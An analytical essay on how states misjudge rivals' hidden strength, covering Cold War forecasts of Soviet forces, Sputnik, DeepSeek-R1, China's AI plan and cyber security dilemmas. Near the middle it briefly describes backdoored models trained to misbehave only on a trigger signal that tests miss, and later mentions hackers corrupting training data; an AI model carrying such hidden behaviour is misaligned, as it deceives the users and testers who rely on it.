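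A later study of Soviet decisions, based on interviews with former officials, found that arms factories did more than the generals to drive the Soviet build-up, according to History News Network. It also found that American analysts exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness because they did not understand this. Both countries seem to have had arms industries that benefited from large orders, and each could mistake the other's orders for a war plan.

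### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

Wohlstetter set out to disprove the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He went through the defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards and collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972. There were 51, and most had a high and a low figure.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the forecast range, as an average share of the real number | High forecasts that exceeded the real number |
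|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 2 |

The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 of 51 cases. Even the high figure was too low in 42 of them, or 82 percent. A government that planned for a level its rival had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding should see the rival exceed it about 10 percent of the time. The defence secretaries said their high figures were above the highest in the secret intelligence estimates, so they thought they were being cautious, but they underestimated how wrong they could be.

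Wohlstetter offers two explanations for why American estimates of Soviet missile forces were too low. After the embarrassment of the missile gap, when they had overestimated those forces, estimators tended to estimate too low. Many Americans also believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought so too. In 1965 McNamara said there was no indication that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. By October 1967 the Soviet Union had 720 launchers, up from 340 a year earlier.

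The finding is solid but narrower than it looks, because Wohlstetter began in 1962, just after the missile gap, and so left out the most famous overestimates. The 51 forecasts are also far from independent. If each were a separate coin toss, the odds against so few being too high would be more than a trillion to one, but eleven forecasts of the same missile programme tend to be wrong together. If each of the four types of weapon counts as one toss, the chance of all four coming out low is one in sixteen. Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* adds that he was writing to undermine the SALT agreement and Nixon's policy of détente with Moscow. A few years later, during the SALT II debate, an essay in The New York Review of Books reviewed twenty years of predictions and concluded the opposite, that warnings of a growing Soviet threat deserved little trust.

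Wohlstetter thought officials sometimes overestimate a rival, sometimes underestimate it "and sometimes even get it right". The wider record supports him. Western analysts, for example, undercounted the Soviet warhead stockpile by thousands.

He also denied that overestimates must cause a spiral, and pointed out that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling since 1961. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, still argues that Cold War history does not fit the idea that each side's weapons provoke the other's. By contrast, McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States had built more missiles than it needed because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a response. Garthoff's limited evidence suggests that Soviet intelligence services exaggerated Western strength and hostility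 too. But the United States stopped at 1,054 land-based missile launchers in 1967 and did not add any when the Soviet Union passed that number. This is hard to reconcile with each state building a fixed multiple of the other's force, although the United States did put more warheads on its missiles instead.

### What a better count could settle

In 1909 the British could count every large German warship afloat and agreed on the total, but they disagreed about the ships Germany had not yet built. American forecasts of Soviet forces went wrong in the 1960s even though satellite counts of Soviet launchers were more accurate than ever. Knowing the present force did not prevent a bad forecast of the future one in either case.

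A better count ended the belief in a missile gap because that belief was partly a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union already had. By mid-1961 US intelligence agencies thought it had dozens of long-range missiles or more, and satellite photographs showed that it didn't. The new count also improved the forecast for 1963, since a missile site took a year and a half or more to build and satellites could photograph the sites already under construction.

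In Wohlstetter's data, when American officials forecast only the completion of Soviet launchers already under construction, the midpoint of their range was on average 3 percent too low for land-based missiles and 2 percent too high for submarine missiles. A land-based launcher took about a year and a half to finish and a submarine's launchers about two and a half years, so the Americans could forecast roughly that far ahead by counting. Beyond that, they had to guess what Soviet leaders would decide, and those leaders may not have decided yet.

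When analysts had little evidence, their estimates depended more on what they assumed the rival wanted than on any rule about caution. The United States expected hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1960, when there were four, but expected too few in 1965. The estimates changed largely because many Americans thought in 1960 that Soviet leaders were racing for superiority, and by 1965 many thought they were content with less. American officials who believe China is determined to win a race in AI will probably find the same evidence more threatening than officials who don't.

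## How did governments react to Sputnik and DeepSeek?

The forecasts that misjudged Soviet forces were mostly secret, but Sputnik in October 1957 and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 were famous within days. Such a surprise can happen because a rival hid a great advance, as commentators often say of both, or because the people in charge ignored the available evidence or did not see why it mattered. If the rival had hidden the work, those who looked hardest should have been about as surprised as everyone else.

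### Sputnik

The Soviet Union was open about its plan to launch a satellite. Both superpowers had promised one for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In the summer of 1957, a Soviet radio magazine published the frequencies on which the satellite would transmit.

Six days after Sputnik's launch on 4 October, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told President Eisenhower and his advisers that it had "not come as a surprise", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). His agencies had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite any time after November 1957, and the launch came only a few weeks before that. They had also seen preparations for a launch, but could not tell whether the rocket would carry a satellite or test a long-range missile.

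The satellite's weight, about 184 pounds, was more of a shock. Eisenhower repeated a Soviet scientist's remark that someone had misplaced a decimal point. The council kept Dulles's figure, and any doubt ended on 3 November, when the Soviet Union launched a second satellite weighing about half a tonne. The intelligence agencies had been right about the satellite, but Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had believed.

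A rocket that can put a heavy object into orbit can also send one to another continent, but Sputnik's launch did not show that the Soviet rocket could hit a city. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August. At his news conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that "you can make target areas the size you please", and that nobody could judge the missile's military use without knowing its accuracy. The dummy warhead in the August test had broken up as it re-entered the atmosphere, which became known later.

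Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions about security "one iota", though he thought the rocket's power was important. In private, one of his officials, Arthur Larson, suggested planning to win the next great breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field. He asked everyone in the room to tell Congress and the press that the government had a good plan and would stick to it.

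Eisenhower had reasons for calm that he could not share. Quarles had told him on 8 October that the army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more earlier. Eisenhower also wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union, and had worried that other countries would object to spacecraft passing overhead, but nobody had protested about Sputnik. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, Quarles remarked that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", and Eisenhower asked about a reconnaissance satellite. The next day a reporter asked whether satellites were very important for watching other countries, and he answered, "Not at this time, no."

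President Eisenhower played down an obvious Soviet success but gave the public little evidence for his confidence. Politicians and ordinary Americans reacted with shock and demanded more spending on the military and on science education, according to the National Archives. On 6 December 1957, the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket collapsed in flames on live television. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that whoever controlled outer space would have "total control over the earth", but a small radio transmitter in orbit did not support so large a conclusion.

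Eisenhower soon gave way on much of his plan. He had avoided committing himself at the October news conference when a reporter asked whether he would combine the government's missile units, whose rivalry seemed to be slowing them down. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run projects that the army, navy and air force had been fighting over. In July Congress passed the law creating the space agency NASA, and in August it passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans, science teaching and foreign languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) attributes both laws to fear of Soviet competition in high technology. That fear explains their timing, but members of Congress had been trying for years to pass federal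 aid for education, and Sputnik gave them the votes they needed.

The new school laboratories that the United States built after Sputnik did not threaten the Soviet Union, but its military response did. In December 1957 it offered its NATO allies medium-range missiles, partly to reassure them, and Turkey eventually accepted fifteen. These stood close to the Soviet border, and their removal was part of the secret bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American satellites ended the belief in a missile gap by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of rockets of the type that launched Sputnik.

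Opacity explains little of the surprise at the launch, since the officials with the best information expected it, but it explains more of the fear that followed. The Soviet Union had shown everyone its best rocket, but outsiders could not see how many it was building. When Vice President Nixon asked the council how much each country spent on basic research, the CIA could not give him a clear answer. Eisenhower's secrecy added to the fear by keeping Americans from learning things that would have reassured them.

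### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek had been publishing its methods for over a year. A February 2024 paper described the training technique that R1 later used, and another in May explained how the company had cut the memory its models needed. In November it released a preview of its reasoning model, which it said matched an early version of o1 on difficult mathematics. On 26 December it released V3, the model R1 is based on, and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million. The Japan Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek "didn't come out of nowhere" and blamed the surprise on American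 assumptions of superiority.

Much of the alarm was about the cost, which many people misunderstood. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with American export rules. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in its paper on V3 that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which was about $60 million for that cluster alone at roughly $30,000 per chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate is also uncertain because it depends on how many chips DeepSeek had, which outsiders could not count.

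An observer could also have roughly predicted the $5.6 million. The compute used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, about 27 months before DeepSeek trained V3. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the cost falls over 27 months by a factor of 2^(27/8), or about ten, to $5 million. Epoch AI's range of halving times, five to fourteen months, gives predictions from $1 million to $13 million. V3 was somewhat better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did well, but it was not far ahead of the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument that January, though he was also arguing for tighter export controls.

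Investors took a month to react to the published cost. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent on 27 January, cutting the company's market value by $589 billion. By then DeepSeek's app had become one of the most popular in the world. Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, called this a "Sputnik moment". Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* puts the fall in American technology shares at about a trillion dollars. Investors reasoned that if good models were this cheap, companies would need fewer chips. They had changed their minds by the summer, when Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

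President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said a cheaper way to build AI could be a good thing. Others drew darker conclusions. Ledgett, a former intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that "China is in charge of this", and that anyone who doubted the government's involvement had not been paying attention. He may be right that Beijing could get any information it wanted from the company. But he was relying on what he already believed about the Chinese government, since neither the model nor the papers could have shown whether it was involved.

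### Did American intelligence miss it?

Jason Ross Arnold, in his critique of proposals to deter superintelligence by sabotage, suggests that R1 may have shocked even the intelligence agencies. He quotes an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and the article infers from this that the agencies had done no more than initial research.

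The passage that Arnold quotes omits the article's reservations. Most of the agencies' work is classified, so outsiders cannot know what they had reported. Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The agencies may have overlooked the company, or they may have written about it for officials who didn't read the report or see why it mattered. Officials also have an incentive to say that nobody warned them.

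Either way, the agencies could have learned about DeepSeek without spies. The same article points out that Chinese newspapers had profiled the company in detail in 2023, that SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and that its home city of Hangzhou was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. It also suggests that the agencies might not have known what American engineers knew because their rules treat an analyst's conversation with an American technology company as foreign intelligence collection, which requires a long approval process.

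A former employee of the Chinese company Baidu argues in World Economic Forum (2025) that China's engineers, data centres and research made a model as good as DeepSeek's R1 an obvious possibility. This is fair about China as a whole, but nobody could have predicted from those strengths which company would succeed, or when. Many countries with good engineers have not produced a comparable model.

DeepSeek did keep some things hidden, including how many chips it had, how it had obtained them, and how much it had learned from the answers of American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP later concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models illegally, and cited reports that it used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, an unnamed senior official told Reuters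 that the company was helping China's military and had tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. These allegations concern the company's conduct and are not needed to explain why its model was good.

Inattention therefore explains the surprise better than opacity does, but opacity better explains the arguments that followed. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Congress that Washington's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its model, because the government had no team that could check it quickly. Anyone with enough chips could have run R1 on the day it came out.

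### From one shock to the next

The House committee recommended wider export controls and preparations for "strategic surprise". Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. But the United States founded no new agency and passed no law comparable to those of 1958. President Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in data centres, the day after R1 came out. It is sometimes described as a reply to DeepSeek, but the companies had been preparing it for much longer. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again.

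The US government responded most directly to Fist's complaint by testing the models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek that September and found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. One smaller American model also cost users about a third less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI's job includes advancing American leadership in AI, so a Chinese reader might distrust its choice of tests, but DeepSeek's weights are public and anyone can repeat the tests. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, and again found it months behind.

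By July 2026 the government could respond much faster. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month, and on 23 July the British and American testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On tests of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 32.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

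The political reaction still followed the pattern of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 had immediately topped a popular coding ranking, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took the latest Chinese advances as proof that America must not slow itself down with excessive regulation. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* mentions a Bloomberg columnist who called China's progress a possible "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened their case against regulation. Sacks was not contradicting the testers, since a model can be excellent at coding and poor at attacking browsers. But the quick official testing does not seem to have changed what anyone in Washington wanted to do.

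### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

People often say that China had its own "Sputnik moment". In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that Chinese people have played for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat China's best player, Ke Jie. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

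According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. By that definition, AlphaGo was closer to a Sputnik moment for China than DeepSeek was for the United States, which was still ahead in AI in January 2025. The evidence that AlphaGo led to China's AI plan is weaker. Quartz and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) both rely on The New York Times, which spoke to two unnamed professors who advised the government. TVO's account opens with Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo, which came too late to have started much of the planning.

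| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", an industrial programme that later includes AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies publish a plan for robotics |
| August 2016 | A senior Chinese scientist calls for a national AI plan lasting ten years or more |
| October–December 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
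| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" to its list of heavily funded science projects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its AI plan |

The scientist who spoke in August 2016 was Tan Tieniu, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016). In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, published the same year, Pan (2016) argued for the project that became AI 2.0. He mentioned that AlphaGo had shocked the media but gave more space to sensors, big data and the needs of Chinese cities and factories. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within sixty years. Ding concludes that the 2017 plan formalised work that local governments, companies and ministries had already begun. AlphaGo probably made it easier to get money and attention for that work, as Sputnik had for the education bill.

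DeepMind's method was not secret either, because the company had published it in *Nature* two months before the match with Lee. But Chinese officials misread the American government. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Ding says some of them took the three Obama reports to mean that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, adds that they expected a major American strategy to follow. President Trump did not issue one until February 2019, and it included no new funding.

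American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the Chinese plan of 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), the plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and says that the major developed countries were rushing out strategies of their own. Ding estimated at the time that China had about half of America's overall potential in AI, scoring 17 to America's 33 on an index he called a first attempt. So Chinese officials overestimated an American strategy, and Americans then treated the Chinese reply as a sign of strength. This looks very much like a spiral that began with published documents, which each side took as evidence of what the other had already achieved.

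Beijing's response to the American models that companies held back in 2026 is harder to determine. Semafor reports that Xi Jinping used a July speech at China's main AI conference to present the country as the world's benefactor in open-source AI. He spoke three months after Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, and the contrast suited him. But the speech is weak evidence of a response to the American restrictions, because he had other reasons to promote Chinese models abroad.

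### Why do the tests not reassure anyone?

In December 2026 Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued that American anxiety about China is "less of a capability problem than a psychological one". She says many people in Washington are still living in the DeepSeek shock, whatever the tests show. This matters because American leaders often say they would slow down only with a comfortable lead. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as they were ahead of China.

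Qian finds six beliefs behind the anxiety. Three are about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about what happens to finished models (their sales, how widely people use them, and the popularity of open-weight models). She thinks people mistake a government's ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and a few striking examples for the whole picture.

Some well-known researchers have returned to China from American laboratories, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same pages. An increasing share of progress comes from later training on specialised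 data, and China's specialised-data industry is well behind America's.

Her treatment of electricity is more mixed. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but she replies that it has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. Neither point matters much for AI, because a data centre needs spare power near its site, whatever the national average. Her better reply is that China cannot turn extra power into AI without more advanced chips, which it lacks.

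Chinese developers have said similar things about themselves. In The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, from January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, though, thought China could catch up in that time. They may have been sincere, but companies that want more chips and government support benefit from saying they are behind.

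The best case for anxiety accepts that American models lead on tests. One version is that the lead is too small to be useful. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Another version, from an article in The Cipher Brief, is that the winner will be the country whose armed forces adopt AI fastest. If American companies finish a model seven months before Chinese companies finish an equally good one, but American forces take 18 months to put it to use and Chinese forces take 10, the Chinese forces will have theirs in service a month earlier. Benchmarks don't measure the speed of adoption, and outsiders know little about how quickly either military is adopting its models.

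Graham Webster of Stanford University argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that an American model may be able to do some tasks that no Chinese model can, but someone who needs to run a strong model on their own computers, without the developer's permission, may only be able to get one from China. He also rejects the idea that Chinese models are good "only because of distillation", so it is risky to assume that Chinese progress would stop if American companies guarded their models better.

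The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives the most detailed version in a joint report on Chinese models, released in November. It found that the models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use was hard to track. The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose telephone equipment a congressional committee called a threat in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it worked, and Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

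A country can come to depend on a model that is six months behind, so this danger would remain even if every test in Qian's article were right. The part about hidden behaviour is harder to assess. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular signal, which an ordinary test would be unlikely to include. But this could also be done to an American model, and part of the committee's evidence is in a classified annex.

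## What does competition in cyberspace show about power that cannot be seen?

Governments have hacked one another's computers for decades, but outsiders can see very little of how good they are at it. Satellites can't photograph a list of software flaws or count the networks a rival's hackers have already entered. If hidden strength pushes states into spirals, cyberspace is a good place to look for them.

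### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan (2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking. He argues that two states that don't wish to harm each other, but don't trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

A country can build a missile at home and aim it almost anywhere, but a serious cyber attack takes months or years of exploring the target's network. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, would have been useless against North Korea's. A state that might one day want to attack therefore has to enter the target's network early. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, retells one of Buchanan's examples, in which American hackers entered Iran's air defence, transport and financial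 networks in case nuclear diplomacy failed.

States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) that in the 2000s the United States broke into the computers of Chinese hackers to learn who they were and how they worked, and used what it learned to protect its own systems.

The access that lets a spy read files usually also lets an attacker delete them, and a 2013 Chinese military textbook says that switching from spying to attacking can take a single keystroke. An intruder's promise only to spy would be worth little, since the intruder could change its mind. There is some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had started out as spies. The target therefore has reason to treat any intruder in an important network as a possible attacker, and to do more hacking of its own.

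Kello thinks competition in cyberspace differs from the older security dilemma, in which states doubted each other's intentions but had reliable information about each other's weapons. Rivals in cyberspace are unsure of both, and people who worry about AI's opacity fear the same uncertainty about AI. Buchanan thinks the most dangerous position is to know that a rival is building something but not how powerful it is.

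Some reviewers accepted Buchanan's account of how hacking works but doubted that it leads to conflict. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), Rebecca Slayton objects that states hack for many reasons besides their own cybersecurity, including industrial theft. She also denies that attackers have a general advantage, because an isolated, well-run network is much harder to enter than an ordinary one. Buchanan agrees, but replies that a security dilemma requires only that policymakers believe attackers have the advantage, as he says many do.

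Jon Lindsay's more damaging objection is that a cyberattack usually reveals the access that made it possible, so a state that values its spying has a reason not to attack. He thinks constant low-level hacking may even make war less likely, because it gives rivals a way to compete without fighting.

### Why cyber power stays hidden

Unlike a new tank, a cyber weapon may stop working once the enemy has seen it, because it often depends on a flaw that the other side could repair in days. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes three unattractive choices for the owner of such a weapon. If the owner keeps it secret, it deters nobody. If the owner only claims to have it, the rival may not believe the claim, and if the owner demonstrates it, the rival can fix the flaw.

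They suggest asking whether the owner could replace the capability and how easily the rival could counter it. In their Cold War examples, American officials made different choices.

| American capability | What the Soviet Union could do about it | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking Soviet missile submarines, 1960s | Build quieter submarines | Kept it secret, until a spy ring gave it away |
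| Interfering with Soviet military command systems, early 1980s (according to East German intelligence) | Repair the weaknesses fairly easily | Kept it secret |
| Listening to Soviet air defence radio, 1983 | Change its codes and procedures, slowly and at great expense | Revealed it, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner |
| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | Look for ways to detect them | Let the Soviets know that they worked, but apparently fed them false details |

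We can put the choice into a rough formula. Let W be the military value of the secret, p the chance that the rival will counter it once it is known, r the share of the lost value that the owner could replace, and D the political gain from revealing it. Revealing is worthwhile if

D > p(1 − r)W

Suppose W is 100 and D is 20. If the rival will very probably fix the problem (p = 0.9) and the owner has little to replace the capability with (r = 0.1), the owner loses 81 by revealing it. That is more than D, so the owner should stay silent. If the rival is slow (p = 0.3) and the owner has other ways to do the same job (r = 0.6), the owner loses 12, which is less than D. Most secret software flaws are closer to the first case, although a state with hundreds of them can reveal one and lose little.

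Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival might struggle to respond. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, writes that a country may gain allies by looking like the likely winner, and that a state can often show what a weapon does without showing how it works.

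Secrecy also leaves a government unsure of its own strength. Green and Long say that very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret programmes. In war games, players sometimes learn only that a secret weapon exists and will work, which one designer called "magic pixie dust". Holmes notes that a weapon may perform badly if its users never get to practise with it.

### Did hidden power lead to escalation?

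Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected public reports of cyber operations between rival states. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, they started from pairs of countries that scholars already considered long-standing rivals. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen used a version of the data covering 2000 to 2016 to count how often the victim retaliated in cyberspace within a year.

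| Response to the operation | Number | Share of 272 |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber response | 183 | 67% |
| Low-level response, such as defacing a website | 54 | 20% |
| Stronger response, as part of American counter-operations against Russia and China | 25 | 9% |
| Other stronger response | 10 | 4% |

Responses to cyber operations usually matched them in severity, and very few were more severe. Hacking sometimes seems to have replaced a more harmful response. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, junk traffic flooded Turkish banks and government websites, which was much less harmful than a missile attack would have been.

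The data leave out operations that nobody reported. Intrusions that the victim never found could not have provoked a response, so omitting them matters less than omitting those that the victim found and answered in secret. The table also doesn't count responses outside cyberspace, such as sanctions and criminal charges.

Even if none of the 272 operations provoked an armed attack, each could have carried a small risk of doing so. If that risk were 1.1 percent and independent across operations, the chance of seeing no armed attack would be 0.989^272, or about 5 percent. A risk of about 1 percent is low for a single operation, but it adds up for a government that runs hundreds.

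Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, tested Buchanan's claim more directly, using several collections of incidents and tracing how the United States dealt with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea over many years. In the chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace*, they find little support for the idea that spying campaigns create security dilemmas or cause escalation. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against the weaker states, Iran and North Korea, but the Lonergans don't consider any of those operations escalatory either.

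Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did similar damage by different means, and found less support for retaliating with force when the attack came through computers. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer report on a war game with 580 players about cyber threats to nuclear weapons. Uncertainty about whether a rival had compromised their weapons did not push players into using them first. The researchers were more worried by players who trusted their own cyber weapons too much and so planned bolder attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. These results are some evidence against the view that governments always assume a rival is stronger when they are uncertain.

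Scholars attribute this calm mainly to how little damage most cyber attacks do. Leaders can absorb the loss, and because the attacks are secret, they can ignore them without looking weak.

### The crisis that has not happened

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary times. Writers for the Atlantic Council argue that there is no evidence the restraint would hold in a military crisis, and good theoretical reason to fear it wouldn't.

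Buchanan and Cunningham consider what might happen in a crisis between the United States and China. Each side would search its networks more carefully than usual, so it would be more likely to find intruders who might have been there for years. It would have little time to find out what they wanted. The political leaders deciding how to respond might not know how routine such intrusions are, and the specialists who do know might not be consulted.

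A government in this position might strike because it feared losing its command systems, or because the intrusion gave it a reason for a fight it already wanted. It might also be unconcerned, or be alarmed but hold back because the dispute was not worth a war. The researchers compared what each country's military had written about the problem to judge which of these was most likely.

American policy documents noted that a rival could mistake spying for preparation to attack, but by 2018 American commanders were confident that they could manage the risk. Chinese military texts also noted that the two activities look alike but barely discussed the danger of confusing them. Both countries could therefore enter a crisis believing that their own intrusions would cause no trouble. The researchers conclude that the risk "cannot be dismissed", but admit that their evidence could also mean that both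 sides accept such intrusions. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, draws a calmer conclusion from the same kind of incident data as Valeriano and his colleagues, that states under cyber attack do not inevitably assume the worst.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept the strong evidence that cyber operations have generally not led to wider conflict, but argue that they could escalate an acute crisis. Cyber weapons work best as a surprise, so a government that thinks war is coming anyway may be tempted to use them early. If they are right, the general lack of escalation since 2000 is a poor guide to what would happen in such a crisis.

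### Building up without fighting

Incident data can show whether hacking leads to war, but not whether it makes states build more hacking power, because the data cover operations and leave out budgets, staff and stocks of secret software flaws.

Cyber forces have grown. The United States set up Cyber Command in 2010, and by 2018 it had 133 teams and a new strategy that justified constant activity in foreign networks by citing Chinese and Russian actions. China merged its military hacking and spying units during its reforms of 2015 and 2016, and made its cyber troops a separate force in 2024. Nye cites a count of state-sponsored cyber attacks that rose from one in 2005 to more than twenty in a single year by the time he was writing, though researchers had also become better at finding them.

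It is harder to say how much of this growth came from fear of what rivals were hiding. Lindsay, who is sceptical about escalation, thinks something like a cybersecurity dilemma probably drives innovation and the spread of hacking tools. Slayton points out that agencies wanting larger budgets and companies selling security products also gain from alarm. Hacking is also useful whatever anyone else does, so states might have built these forces even if they had known exactly what their rivals had. A government that cannot see a rival's cyber power also has no figure to match, unlike the British, who could count German battleships.

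The record fits fairly well with James Fearon's view that the security dilemma causes arms races more than wars. In cyberspace, states have spent a great deal and trusted each other less, but they have rarely responded to hacking with military strikes. Israel bombed a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. For AI, the worry about opacity is at least as much about an expensive, careless race as about a sudden war, so the reassuring evidence on escalation addresses only part of that worry.

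### What carries over to AI

Buchanan's argument applies most directly to spying on AI laboratories. Satellites and public tests reveal little about unreleased models, so a government that wants to know how far a rival has progressed may have to break into the laboratory's network. Once inside, its hackers could read test results and, with enough access, copy the model's weights or quietly corrupt its training data. An engineer who found their software on the training cluster would have trouble telling which of these they intended to do. Jason Ross Arnold's warning that such spying could raise tensions is therefore well founded. Public proposals to deter superintelligence by sabotage increase the danger, because a laboratory that has read them has more reason to think that an intruder is a saboteur.

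Other parts of the cyber precedent don't apply to AI. A company can demonstrate a model without making it less capable, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-6 Astra's test scores. A rival can't cancel another country's skill at mathematics or programming by repairing its own software. In the formula, p is therefore close to zero for most of what a model can do. Even a model that finds software flaws fits the cyber pattern only partly, because its owner can publish one flaw and still use the model to look for more.

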